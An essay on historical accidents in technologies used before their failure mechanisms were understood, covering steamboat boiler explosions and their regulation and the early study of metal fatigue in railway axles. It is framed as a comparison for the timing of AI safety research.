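# Accidents in technologies deployed before they were understood, and what they suggest for the timing of AI safety research

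## What it means for practice to run ahead of theory

People often use a technology long before anyone can explain it. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, partly to explain how the engines worked. Such a delay usually does little harm. It becomes dangerous when nobody can explain how the technology fails, because builders can then tell a sound design from a bad one only by putting it into service and waiting. Steam boilers exploded, railway axles snapped, X-rays injured the doctors who worked with them, suspension bridges collapsed in the wind and welded ships cracked in two, all when the people responsible could not predict which boiler, axle or ship would fail next.

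Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in these episodes. AI developers release systems that they can test but cannot fully explain, and AI safety researchers disagree about how much of the work of understanding failures can be done before release and how much must wait until the systems are in use. The older technologies are relevant to that dispute only if one is careful about what their builders did not know and what finally stopped the accidents.

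A *theory* here means an account of a failure mechanism that can predict failures in designs nobody has built yet. The *gap* is the period when a technology is in use but the people who build and run it cannot predict its main way of failing. During the gap, they usually have *protective practices*, which are rules, devices and habits that reduce harm whether or not anyone can explain why they work. One example is the boiler valve that releases steam when the pressure gets too high.

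### What engineers know

Engineers often make things work before scientists can explain them. Walter Vincenti, who tested wings for the American government's aeronautics laboratories before becoming a historian of technology at Stanford, spent much of his second career arguing against the common view that engineers simply apply principles scientists have already discovered. He told the interviewer in Invention & Technology's *What Engineers Know* that cases in which the theory came first are hard to find. *Working in the Penumbra of Understanding* (Hammack and Anderson, 2022) gives more recent examples of practice preceding theory. In 1938, an engineer built a photocopier using selenium, which conducts electricity when light falls on it, about thirty years before scientists fully understood the effect in the material's glassy form. Frances Arnold won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for breeding enzymes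 by repeated mutation and selection, and she says chemists still struggle to explain how the resulting enzymes work.

In a 1990 book, Vincenti also described technology as "an autonomous body of knowledge". *What Structural Engineers Know* (Schmidt 2008) lists his six categories of that knowledge: basic design concepts, specifications, theoretical tools, quantitative data, practical considerations learned on the job, and the procedures and judgment used in designing. Science contributes to several of these. But a "theoretical tool" may be a formula that rests on little more than past success, and factors of safety count as data, alongside the properties of materials. When the Stanford researchers Diane Bailey and Julie Gainsburg observed structural engineers in three small Californian firms, more than 70 per cent of the knowledge they saw in use had come from practice.

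Knowledge of this sort can be sound without any theory behind it. In the late 1840s the engineer Robert Stephenson needed to carry a railway across the Menai Strait in Wales, and chose a design nobody had built before, two enormous wrought-iron tubes with the trains running inside. He and his colleagues ran tests and discovered that the main danger lay in the top of the tube, where thin plates buckled under compression, a phenomenon new to engineering. They could not foresee what the tests would show, and Vincenti describes the process with a phrase from the psychologist Donald Campbell, "blind variation and selective retention". They found the problem while they were still designing the bridge, and their results were later used in cranes, ships' hulls and eventually aircraft. Even when a technology is new, then, experiments can close the gap before use begins, provided the experimenters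 happen to find the failure that matters.

A theory on paper does not necessarily close the gap between practice and understanding. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti (2001) recalls a 1946 theory of supersonic flight which predicted that a triangular wing would have less drag if its thickest part were moved forward. His team tested two such wings in a wind tunnel and found that the one predicted to have less drag had more. The theory left out air friction, which is greater where the flow is turbulent. The flow was smooth over about a quarter of that wing's surface, compared with about three quarters of the other's. Because the theory covered only part of the drag, it was a poor guide to the total, which is what matters to a designer.

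### Building safely without a theory

Builders once had little choice but to work without physical theory. According to Teichgraeber, Köhler and Straub (2021), they relied on trial and error, intuition and experiments with scale models. Theory began to replace these methods in the eighteenth century, and design codes with a standard margin of strength followed from the late nineteenth.

The simplest way to build without a theory is to copy designs that have worked and change them a little at a time. Airliner makers still work this way. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) notes that they were slow to adopt composite materials, despite their obvious advantages, because giving up aluminium meant giving up decades of knowledge about how it cracks. But the new design has to resemble the old one in the respects that matter, and without a theory nobody knows which respects those are. A slightly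 longer span or slightly colder water may be enough to make a proven design fail.

A *proof test* checks an individual object, such as a finished boiler or chain, by loading it beyond its working load to see whether it holds. A *factor of safety* is applied at the design stage. It is the load at which engineers expect a part to fail, divided by the load they allow it to carry. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, traces the term to an 1858 manual by W. J. M. Rankine, and reports that the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. For most of history, engineers arrived at such numbers through experience, according to *Factors of safety* (2025), a post on an engineer's blog.

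The factor of safety leaves room for ordinary errors. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a single steady pull of 40 tonnes will break an iron rod and the engineer allows it to carry 10, which gives a factor of 4. If the iron turns out a quarter weaker than promised, the rod will break at 30 tonnes. If its users also overload it by half, to 15 tonnes, it still has twice the strength it needs. A proof test at 20 tonnes adds another check, since any rod with a flaw bad enough to break at that load will break in the yard.

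A safety factor protects against scatter in load and strength, and a given factor protects less when the scatter is wider. Lacasse (2022) illustrated this in a lecture on soil engineering by comparing designs that had the same factor of 1.5 but very different chances of failure. If load and strength each vary by about 10 per cent around their averages, following a bell curve, a part with that factor fails roughly three times in a thousand. If they vary by 25 per cent, it fails about 130 times in a thousand.

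Now suppose the original rod can fail in a way its designer has never heard of. Metal can crack under repeated loads much too small to break it once, which engineers call *fatigue*. Say that a sharp corner near the end of the rod will start a crack if the load rises from zero to more than 8 tonnes and falls back a few million times. The working load is 10 tonnes. The rod passes its proof test, works for some years and then breaks, though it has never carried more than 10 tonnes in service. Its safety factor was 4 against a single pull but only 0.8 (8 divided by 10) against fatigue, so it would have broken even with perfect iron and careful users.

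With a safety factor of 6, the engineer would have allowed only 6.7 tonnes, and the rod would have lasted. So a generous margin sometimes protects people from dangers nobody has thought of. Hansson's list of what safety factors are for includes "possibly unknown failure mechanisms" alongside overloads, poor material, imperfect theory and human error. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) calls them indispensable against dangers to which nobody can attach a meaningful probability. But this protection is partly luck, because an engineer who chose 6 could not have known that the rod would fail with any factor below 5. Extra strength also does little to prevent some failures.

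Other practices rely less on guessing how a failure will happen. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing calculation that a new ship cannot sink and that lifeboats would therefore be a waste of money. A good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and lifeboats are of some use whatever sinks the ship.

### Which accidents belong to the gap

Sometimes an accident happens because nobody knows the mechanism behind it. Sometimes specialists in one field know the mechanism, but the people who need that knowledge work in another field and have not heard of it or do not see that it applies. And sometimes the people in charge know about the danger and carry on regardless. Only the first two cases are gaps between practice and theory. The third is negligence, which more research would do little to prevent. No new science was needed to explain why a door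 plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, treats the blowout as a simple, preventable error of manufacture or maintenance.

A less familiar problem is that the relevant knowledge exists, but in a different field. In the 1990s, a German company altered a common bacterium to turn crop waste into alcohol. The US Environmental Protection Agency's early tests used sterile soil, which makes more sense for a chemical than for a living thing. When researchers in Oregon tried the bacterium in living soil with wheat growing in it, the wheat died within two weeks. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) describes this as a possible near miss. Critics dispute how near it was, and the lead researcher withdrew a claim that the agency had formally approved field trials. Still, the agency's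 early tests did not reflect what ecologists already knew about the importance of soil organisms.

Downer coined the term *epistemic accident* for an accident that happens because an engineering belief proves false, although people had good reasons to hold it. The main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988 this Boeing 737 was flying between Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when it lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had designed the skin so that a tear would stop at reinforcing straps and let the air out in a controlled way, and had allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. It had also pressurised and depressurised a half-section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design life, without producing a major crack.

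The test fuselage, however, was new, properly glued and dry. The aircraft in Hawaii was nineteen years old, and salt water had seeped between its poorly bonded sheets. Tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one crack longer than the straps could contain. The design had a factor of safety of 2, but that margin covered only the number of flights, the variable the engineers had thought of. Downer argues that no test fully escapes this problem. Many circumstances might affect the result, a tester can reproduce only some of them, and choosing which ones requires already having a theory about what matters.

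Charles Perrow's older idea of the *normal accident* points to a different cause, the way a system's parts interact. *Accidents, Normal* is concerned with complex systems, whose parts interact in ways designers cannot anticipate, and especially with those that are also tightly coupled, so that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Four faults coincided at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone, but together they caused more than half the reactor core to melt.

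Downer points out that nobody had to rethink how valves work after Three Mile Island, and that the same combination of failures may never occur again, so there was little to learn from the accident. Epistemic accidents are likely to recur, because the same false belief lies behind every machine of the same design, but they stop once somebody corrects it. The difference matters for older technologies such as axles and ships' hulls, which are not complex systems in Perrow's sense. He would class their breaking as component failure, which he regards as preventable. Downer replies that a single part can fail for a reason nobody was in a position to know.

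The idea of an epistemic accident is easy to abuse, as Downer concedes, because any company that has to explain an accident would like to say that nobody could have known. In the Aloha case, the official investigators faulted the airline's maintenance. Downer answers that his argument doesn't depend on this example. If even the best engineering beliefs are uncertain, and false beliefs cause some accidents, then epistemic accidents must exist. That seems right, but it leaves open how common they are, and experts classify the same accident differently. Perrow counts the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as clearly avoidable. Downer thinks it can also be read as a case in which engineers had no sure way, before the launch, to tell a fatal anomaly in the booster rockets from a harmless one.

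A technology's classification can change as theory advances, even if the technology stays the same. The sea defences of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan reflected the best seismology available when engineers designed them. By the time a tsunami overwhelmed them in 2011, they had arguably fallen behind the science. Classifying an accident therefore requires knowing what people had been told by a given date and whether they could have understood it.

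### The questions and the cases

That makes the questions for each technology fairly concrete. What was unknown, and was it unknown to everyone or only to the people in that trade? Whom did the technology hurt, and how many in proportion to use, since deaths can rise simply because more people are using it? What warnings had appeared, and could anyone at the time have understood them? What reduced the harm? Accidents, standards, experiments and theory may all deserve some credit, and the order in which they came matters as much as which ones contributed.

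The five main cases are steam boilers, which the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson has compared with computer software; railway axles and, a century later, airliners that cracked from fatigue; X-rays and radium; suspension bridges; and welded ships. Each was in use while its main way of failing was still poorly understood, and each did serious harm. A workable theory eventually arrived in each case, so we can roughly date when the gap between use and understanding began and ended. Nuclear weapons and reactors serve as the contrast, because physicists had much of the theory before anyone built either. The selection leans towards disasters and leaves out technologies like the photocopier, which also ran ahead of its theory but caused no disaster.

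## Steam boilers, 1816 to 1914

Steamboats reached the Mississippi in 1811, and within twenty years the economy of every town on the river relied on them, according to *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019). The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened on 9 June 1816, during the trial run of the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio. One end of a cylinder blew off, and scalding water hit crewmen who had gathered on deck to haul in an anchor. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, reports that 185 steamboats blew up on western rivers over the next three decades, compared with 45 in the rest of the country.

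Western rivers were shallow and fast, so boats there needed light, powerful engines. Eastern boats ran on steam at 4 to 8 pounds per square inch (psi). Pressures on western boats started at 50 to 125 psi and had passed 200 by the mid-1850s, according to Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008). *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that some of the men who tended these engines had apprenticed for only three months.

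People knew that a boiler burst when the steam pressure was too much for the iron, but they were puzzled that most explosions happened at or near a dock, sometimes just as a boat that had been running without trouble pulled away. The explosions were also so violent that many people thought ordinary steam pressure could not fully explain them.

### How a boiler bursts

By the late 1830s a typical western boat carried a row of up to seven boilers. Each was a wrought-iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, lying on its side with a fire at one end. Two wide tubes called flues carried hot gas through the water inside. The plates were a quarter of an inch thick and riveted together.

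Steam pushes outwards on the shell and tries to split it lengthwise. Imagine slicing the boiler in half from end to end. For each inch of its length, the steam forces the two halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the diameter, and only two strips of plate, one on each side, hold them together. Engineers call the resulting pull on each square inch of metal the *hoop stress*:

stress = pressure × diameter / (2 × thickness)

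In 1852 Congress set a limit of 110 psi for a new boiler of these dimensions. At that pressure the hoop stress is 110 × 42 / (2 × 0.25), or 9,240 psi. Seams are weaker than solid plate because the rivet holes remove metal. In tests in the late 1830s, the Manchester engineer William Fairbairn found that a seam with one row of rivets was about 56 per cent as strong as the plate, and a seam with two rows about 70 per cent. If good plate tears at 50,000 psi, a single-riveted seam fails when the stress in the plate reaches 28,000 psi, which corresponds to a steam pressure of about 333 psi in this boiler. At the legal limit, the boiler therefore had a factor of safety of about 3. River engineers usually ran their boilers at 175 to 200 psi, and at 200 psi the factor was only 1.7.

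In the seventeenth century the French physicist Edme Mariotte had already worked out that the thickness of a pipe must increase with its diameter and with the pressure inside. But the formula works only if an engineer puts the right numbers into it, and on the rivers those numbers could change without anyone noticing. An engineer who wedged the safety valve shut let the pressure rise. Rust that ate through half a plate's thickness doubled the stress in what remained. Some manufacturers stamped poor iron as good, and some boilers had plates so thin that the sides visibly moved in and out as the engine's valves opened and closed.

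Low water was a less obvious danger. At 110 psi water boils at about 345°F, and water covering the flues keeps their iron close to that temperature, even though the gas inside is far hotter. Bernhardt reports that on a steamboat the water typically stood only an inch above the flues, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. If the level dropped and exposed the flues, the iron could become red hot and lose most of its strength.

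Boats blew up at docks partly because the pumps that fed their boilers ran off the main shaft. When the engine stopped, so did the pumps, while the fire kept boiling water away. Passengers increased the danger when they crowded to one side and tilted the boat, because water then ran through a connecting pipe from the higher boilers to the lower ones and left the higher flues bare.

Steam squeezes a boiler's flue from the outside, so the flue buckles inwards instead of bursting, and the hoop stress formula cannot predict the pressure at which this happens. Fairbairn did not publish his experiments on this until 1858, when he showed that a long flue collapses at a lower pressure than a short one of the same width.

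Most of the violence of a boiler explosion comes from the water. *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), by Marten, the chief engineer of an English company that inspected and insured boilers, describes the sequence. Once the shell tears, the pressure on the water drops. The water is already far hotter than its normal boiling point, so much of it turns to steam at once and blows the boiler apart. People who inspected the wreckage often mistook the effects of this steam for the cause of the original tear.

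By 1866 Marten had collected records of 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people. He could not assign a cause to 397 of them. Of the rest, he put 145 down to wear and corrosion, 137 to excessive pressure, 125 to faulty construction or neglected repairs, 119 to collapsed flues and 114 mainly to low water or deposits that kept water off the plates. The other nine had outside causes such as lightning. He warned that many of these attributions were probably wrong, but no single cause dominates the list, so a remedy for any one of them would not have prevented most of the explosions.

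### The Franklin Institute experiments

In 1830 people were still guessing why boilers exploded. Some believed that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and that the mixture then exploded. Others blamed electricity. A third group thought that when water met overheated metal or steam, it turned to vapour faster than any valve could release it. The inventor Jacob Perkins set out a version of this last idea in *On the explosion of boilers of steam engines*, which the Royal Society in London received in 1828.

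In February 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to look into such accidents. The Franklin Institute, a society for the mechanical arts in Philadelphia, had already begun an inquiry but could afford only to send out questionnaires. Ingham read about the inquiry in a newspaper and offered money. Alexander Dallas Bache, a young professor of natural philosophy, listed experiments that he expected to cost about $1,500. Historians generally regard the Treasury's payment as the first federal grant for scientific research.

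Bache's group built two small boilers. One was a glass cylinder with brass ends, 14 inches long and 8 inches across, and they could watch the water through the glass. The other was iron, three feet long and a foot across, and sat in a brick furnace. Both had thermometers in the water and the steam, and a gauge to show whether the apparent water level was the true one. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure the strength of iron and copper at different temperatures. The investigators also blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia.

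The experimenters disproved the hydrogen theory by finding that water in a boiler did not break down into an explosive mixture of gases. Red-hot iron can take the oxygen out of steam and leave hydrogen, but the hydrogen then has no free oxygen to burn with. In the quarry they raised the pressure slowly until a boiler burst, and the explosion was as destructive as any on the rivers. This disproved the western steamboat men's belief that only a sudden rise in pressure could cause an explosion.

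When the Institute's experimenters injected water into very hot, dry steam, the pressure fell, and the more water they injected the further it fell. This refuted a popular theory that the water would flash into vapour and burst the boiler. The Institute found some support for another version of the theory, in which the water lands on red-hot iron. Johnson dropped heated iron into water and found that nine pounds of iron produced about a pound of steam. He calculated that if a tilted boat righted itself and water ran back over red-hot flues, the pressure could reach 906 psi. Marten, writing thirty years later, thought that sudden rises in pressure were seldom to blame and that far more boilers failed because wear or corrosion had gradually weakened them.

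The Institute reported on explosions in 1836 and on materials in 1837. It recommended inspection, minimum standards for safety devices and crews, and penalties for misuse. Few of the people who ran boilers heard about it. Outside the Institute's journal, only 500 copies of the report on explosions were printed. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, issued 10,000 copies of a new report that included long extracts from it. Langlois and colleagues suggest that year as a turning point in popular understanding.

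Engineers did not always read published reports on explosions. Thomas Haldeman, a steamboat captain, saw the *Knoxville* blow up at New Orleans in December 1850. He wrote that earlier that day a boy had offered the boat's engineer a pamphlet on explosions, and that the engineer had replied that he understood his business and had no use for such books. As late as 1866, a jury in Leicester blamed a boiler explosion on gas, though Marten thought the cause was a shell weakened by its manhole.

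### What thermodynamics contributed

Thermodynamics came too late to be the theory boilermakers lacked. When Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) set out its two main laws around 1850, boiler explosions on the western rivers had already become much rarer in proportion to travel. The successful safety law of 1852 did not depend on their work.

The laws of thermodynamics limit how much work an engine can get from a given amount of heat, and they help explain why a burst boiler does so much damage. But an engineer couldn't use them alone to predict the pressure at which a riveted seam would tear, or to tell when the water had fallen below the flues. For that, the engineer needed to know the strength of iron plate, hot and cold, and the condition of the particular boiler.

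Bache's focus on heat may have been a distraction. Bernhardt argues that Bache regarded heat as the root cause of explosions and pressure as secondary, and that he designed the experiments with a heat-sensing alarm in mind. The alarm would use an alloy that melted at a chosen temperature, a device the French already required. With Bache's guidance, the inventor Cadwallader Evans developed it into a "safety guard", and by 1855 the Treasury had put it on hundreds of boats. Engineers called it a humbug and a nuisance, and by the early 1860s they had got rid of it.

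Bache's aim does not appear in the published reports, so Bernhardt infers it from the pattern of the experiments. Johnson's work shows that the Institute also took the strength of metal seriously. Still, the remedy that Bache's group developed most fully failed in service. William Redfield, an agent for steamboat companies, had favoured the simpler remedy of stronger boilers and qualified engineers to run them.

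### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

On 25 April 1838 the *Moselle*, one of the fastest boats on the Ohio, exploded near Cincinnati moments after picking up a group of immigrants. White puts the dead at 81 and Langlois and colleagues at 151, while the figures in *Invention & Technology* (more than 300 passengers and 117 survivors) imply more than 180. The Senate had already approved a steamboat bill. After the explosion the House dropped its resistance, and in July Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*.

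The law was weak. Inspectors had to say whether a boiler was "sound and fit for use", but Congress did not tell them how to find out. Their only income from the job was a fee from the owner for each inspection. One clause required crews to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, to keep the pressure down. Some experts thought this dangerous. Bache had warned in 1831 that opening the valve by hand could make the water foam up over hot metal and cause an explosion.

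In August 1852 Congress passed an amending Act that was much more specific. It took effect on the western rivers on 1 January 1853.

| | 1838 | 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Chosen by federal judges; $5 per inspection from the owner | Salaried officials under nine federal supervisors |
| Boiler inspection | Every six months, with no set test | Every year, with a water-pressure test at 1.5 times working pressure |
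| Pressure limit | None | 110 psi for a new 42-inch boiler of quarter-inch plate |
| Water | No minimum level | At least 4 inches above the flues, moving or stopped |
| Iron | No standard | Plates stamped with maker and quality |
| Engineers | "Experienced and skilful", in the owner's judgment | Federal licence, renewed yearly |
| Penalties | Up to ten years' hard labour for fatal negligence; any explosion counted as evidence of negligence | Up to 18 months in prison for overloading a valve, or for low water that led to an explosion |

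The water test was a proof test of the kind described earlier. Inspectors filled the boiler with water and pumped up the pressure. Because water hardly compresses, a boiler that failed would split without exploding. Inspectors could find a bad plate or a rusted seam this way without knowing what had weakened it. The test could not show whether the engineer would later let the water run low, so the rules on pumps, gauges and licences also mattered, but ferries and tugs were exempt from both the test and the rules.

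### Whether the laws worked

In a 1966 article, the historian John Burke presented these laws as rescuing a failing system. He wrote that boat owners' self-interest had not protected the public, and that as deaths mounted, scientists and engineers helped persuade a reluctant Congress to act. In a 1994 draft, Langlois and colleagues dispute that the system was failing. They use new estimates of river traffic to calculate the hazard rate (explosions per million miles travelled by passengers and crew) for each year from 1825 to 1860.

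Their tables imply that explosions on the western rivers rose from about 4 in 1825 to 16 in 1852. But people travelled about forty times as far on the rivers in 1852, so the hazard rate fell tenfold, from 0.080 to 0.008 explosions per million person-miles. Anyone who read the newspapers would still have thought that things were getting worse, and a letter in Scientific American recalled disasters as "constantly on the increase" before the 1852 law. In 1853 there were about 5 explosions, and the rate fell to 0.002.

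Yearly counts this small are a poor guide, so it is safer to compare longer periods. The tables imply 103 explosions and about 1,190 deaths from 1845 to 1852, and 47 explosions and about 580 deaths from 1853 to 1860, when travel was more than 70 per cent higher. Explosions and deaths relative to travel both fell by nearly three-quarters.

Langlois and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the law from improvements that would have happened anyway. After allowing for the passage of time, the age of the fleet and crowding on board, they found an explosion rate about 65 per cent lower from 1853 onwards. They found no significant drop when they repeated the analysis as if the law had taken effect in 1848 or 1850. They then ran a Chow test, which checks whether separate equations for the years before and after a change fit the data better than one equation for the whole period. They reported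 a result of 5.31, but the figures in their calculation give about 3.9. Both values exceed the threshold of 2.71, so the error doesn't change their conclusion.

They report no significant effect from the 1838 Act, though they don't print that model. The raw figures are less clear. Their tables imply 59 explosions from 1833 to 1838 and 48 from 1839 to 1844, while travel nearly doubled, so the rate of explosions relative to travel more than halved just after the Act. This may be coincidence, since the rate had been just as low in 1831 and 1832, and it is hard to see how a cursory $5 inspection could have done so much. But the pattern does count against the claim of steady improvement, because most of the fall before 1852 had happened by 1840, and the rate then declined only slightly until the second law took effect.

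Explosions later became less frequent partly because mechanics were improving boilers before Congress required it. Just before 1852, many boats acquired a "doctor" pump, which had its own engine and could feed the boilers while the boat was stopped. Boilermakers replaced brittle cast-iron ends with wrought iron, and around 1850 a new kind of glass made it practical to see the water level through a tube. Langlois and colleagues suspect that research and the spread of knowledge may have mattered more than regulation. Even so, they estimate that without the 1852 law the explosion rate would have been more than four times as high in 1853 and about 1.7 times as high in 1860. If those estimates are right, the law made boats much safer years earlier than they would otherwise have been.

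Bernhardt is more sceptical, citing David Denault's 1993 doctoral thesis as showing that nobody can prove the inspection service reduced the death rate. Yet Denault also co-wrote the 1994 draft, which finds that the law had a significant effect on both explosions and deaths. Bernhardt also reports that, in practice, inspectors were satisfied if they could keep pressures down to 170 psi, far above the legal limit of 110 psi. If the law worked, it probably did not do so by holding boats to that limit. The yearly test, better pumps and gauges, and the licensing of engineers are more likely explanations, but the figures cannot separate their effects.

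### Insurers, inspectors and the 1914 code

The worst explosion happened twelve years after the 1852 Act took effect. On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi near Memphis with more than 2,000 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. Estimates of the dead range from about 1,100 to 1,800. The boat was subject to federal inspection and had passed that spring, although the trade magazine Design World attributes the disaster partly to a lack of boiler regulations. Days before the explosion, a mechanic had patched a leaking boiler at Vicksburg. Historians still disagree about whether the patch failed, the water was low, or the overloaded boat rolled and sent water surging over hot metal.

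After the disaster, Congress amended the law to require a reliable water gauge on every boiler and a safety valve that the crew could not tamper with. It also limited the plates of new boilers heated from outside to a thickness of three-tenths of an inch. Under the hoop stress formula, thicker plate can withstand more pressure, but heat takes longer to pass through thick iron, so the side facing the fire gets hotter. Beyond a certain thickness, extra metal could make a boiler less safe.

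On land, private companies did much of the inspecting. After a cast-iron boiler killed several people in London in 1815, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, inspection, and two safety valves set to open at a third of the test pressure. Parliament did not impose these rules on factories. According to Electric Scotland, Fairbairn, who built steam engines and had studied many explosions, founded a public association in Manchester in the 1850s to prevent them. Its inspectors regularly visited members' boilers. Before the end of the decade, a Manchester company was selling insurance together with inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the same idea to the United States in 1866.

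An insurer had to pay when a boiler burst, so it had a reason to find faults first. It could also refuse to cover an owner who would not repair them. Its inspectors saw far more boilers than any single owner did. Marten wanted engineers to study records of explosions as lawyers study cases, and he complained that newspapers described the damage at length but left out the boiler's dimensions and pressure. It is hard to measure how many explosions the insurers prevented, because careful owners were probably the most likely to buy a policy.

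From 1882, British boiler owners had to report explosions, and the Board of Trade could investigate them, but Parliament did not require regular examination of factory boilers until 1901. In the United States, rules for boilers on land varied by state, and many states had none.

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It shot up through the building, which collapsed and caught fire, and 58 people died. Massachusetts adopted detailed boiler rules two years later. Other states began writing their own, and manufacturers faced having to build a different boiler for each state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee in 1911 to write a common standard. The committee completed the first ASME boiler code in 1914, and states and cities then began to make it law.

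At the centre of the code is the hoop stress formula, rearranged to give the highest pressure a boiler may carry:

pressure = strength of plate × thickness × joint efficiency / (radius × factor of safety)

*Joint efficiency* is the strength of the seam as a fraction of the plate's strength. The committee set the factor of safety for new boilers at 5. For the river boiler, with single-riveted seams and plate that tears at 50,000 psi, the formula gives a limit of about 67 psi, compared with the 110 psi Congress had allowed.

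The committee would have rejected that boiler in any case, because it prohibited lengthwise seams with overlapping plates on shells more than 36 inches across. Engineers had traced the Grover explosion to a crack in such a seam. The shell is not quite round where two plates overlap, so it bends slightly each time the pressure rises and falls. This can make a crack grow under the overlap, where inspectors will not see it. Boilermakers had known for decades that repeated strain could ruin a boiler. Marten described iron corners that cracked after years of bending back and forth, and the trade book *Steam* warned that uneven heating strained the metal every time an engineer raised steam. By 1914 boilermakers knew which seam to avoid, but they could not yet calculate how long a crack would take to break it.

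## Metal fatigue in railway axles and the Comet airliner

On 8 May 1842, an axle broke on the leading locomotive of a train carrying crowds back to Paris from celebrations of the king's saint's day at Versailles. The carriages piled into the locomotive and caught fire. French railways at the time locked passengers into their carriages. Between 52 and 200 people died, more than in any previous railway accident.

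The failures were puzzling because most of the broken axles had carried their ordinary load for years without any sign of weakness. According to Schütz's *A History of Fatigue* (1996), a member of the Institution of Mechanical Engineers in London had seen a collection of hundreds, if not thousands, of broken axles by 1854.

The usual explanation, that the iron had "crystallised", was wrong. Good wrought iron tears with a fibrous face, rather like wood, whereas some broken axles looked grainy inside. Engineers concluded that years of use had turned the fibres into crystals, which broke under shocks that the fibres would have survived. But iron consists of crystals from the start, and whether a broken face looks fibrous or grainy depends largely on how it broke.

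W. J. M. Rankine, whose later manual introduced the term "factor of safety", provided better evidence in March 1843. His paper *On the causes of the unexpected breakage of the Journals* described five axles from a large collection that had broken after two to four years of running. All five had failed at the sharp inner corner where the journal, the narrower end that turns in the bearing, met the thicker body of the axle. A smooth, regular crack, on average half an inch deep, ran all round the neck. It seemed to have spread inwards from the surface until the sound iron in the middle could no longer withstand the shocks. The iron was still fibrous in every specimen, so crystallisation could not have caused these breaks. Rankine added that when a broken axle looked crystalline, it was hard to prove that the iron had not been crystalline when new.

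He wanted smiths to forge axles with a large curve at the shoulder, so that the fibres ran unbroken around it. In a test of several axles with a curved shoulder at one end and an ordinary one at the other, the ordinary end always broke at the first hammer blow, while the curved end took between five and eight. His advice was good, and engineers still round off such corners because sharp ones concentrate stress, but his reasons were weaker. He thought that the thick part of the axle restricted the natural stretch of the fibres, and that vibration tore the iron apart where the shape changed abruptly. The test also used a few violent blows, whereas his own specimens had cracked over years of ordinary running. Nobody yet knew how heavy a load an axle could bear, or for how long.

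Mail coach operators dealt with axle failures without understanding what caused them. Schütz cites a French book of 1853 reporting that one operator replaced axles after 60,000 kilometres, while another inspected them at 70,000 and had smiths weld up any cracks, which mostly appeared where the axle changed thickness. In 1854 Braithwaite, in *On the Fatigue and consequent Fracture of Metals*, blamed many "apparently unaccountable" railway accidents on the same progressive damage, and put the word "fatigue" into print.

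### Wöhler's experiments

In 1852 the Prussian government appointed August Wöhler, a railway engineer, to a commission on broken axles and derailments, according to the encyclopedia entry *Wöhler, August*. He first measured the load an axle carried in service. From 1858 he fitted wagons with levers that scratched the axle's bending onto a zinc plate, and he recorded the largest bend on each trip, covering 22,000 kilometres in total. To convert the scratches into forces, he bent an axle with a dynamometer fastened to the rims of its wheels. The largest bending force was a third higher than the force from the wagon's standing weight.

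Wöhler expected the journals to wear out after about 200,000 miles. Since the largest bends came less than once a mile, he reasoned that an axle would be safe if it could survive 200,000 of them. He had no measurements of how many bends iron could take, so he had to estimate the load an axle could bear that many times.

Even a steady load bends a turning axle back and forth. The wagon's weight bows the axle slightly, stretching the metal on one side and squeezing it on the other. Half a turn later the sides have swapped, so each turn of the wheel stretches and squeezes every point on the surface once.

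Wöhler reproduced this with a bar gripped at one end in a turning shaft. A spring pulled sideways on the free end with a known force, so he could calculate the stress at the surface from that force and the bar's dimensions. He counted the turns until the bar broke, then repeated the test with a fresh bar of the same metal and the spring slightly slackened. The first machine turned very slowly, so he designed others, which pulled, bent or twisted specimens with and without notches.

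By 1870 he had found that the number of cycles a metal survives depends mainly on the *stress amplitude*, the difference between the highest and lowest stress. The higher the peak stress, the smaller the amplitude needed to break the metal.

As Wöhler reduced the load, the bars lasted for millions of turns. Below a certain stress, which engineers call the *endurance limit*, iron and steel seemed able to last indefinitely. For iron axles, Wöhler recommended a stress of about 17,000 pounds per square inch (psi) in modern units, which would cause failure only after many millions of cycles.

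Wöhler published his results as tables. His successor in Berlin, Spangenberg, plotted them as curves of stress against the number of cycles to failure. In 1910 an American, Basquin, showed that the sloping part of such a curve becomes a straight line on logarithmic scales, which makes it easy to write as a formula. Take an invented iron with an endurance limit of 17,000 psi. Above that limit, suppose that

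cycles to failure = 10,000,000 × (20,000 / stress)^11.4

If a loaded wagon produces a stress of 18,000 psi at the surface of the axle, the formula gives a life of about 33 million cycles. A wheel three feet across turns about 560 times in a mile, so the axle will break after roughly 59,000 miles. At 20,000 miles a year, that is about three years, which is close to how long Rankine's specimens lasted. If the railway overloads the wagon and the stress rises to 20,000 psi, the axle will last less than 18,000 miles.

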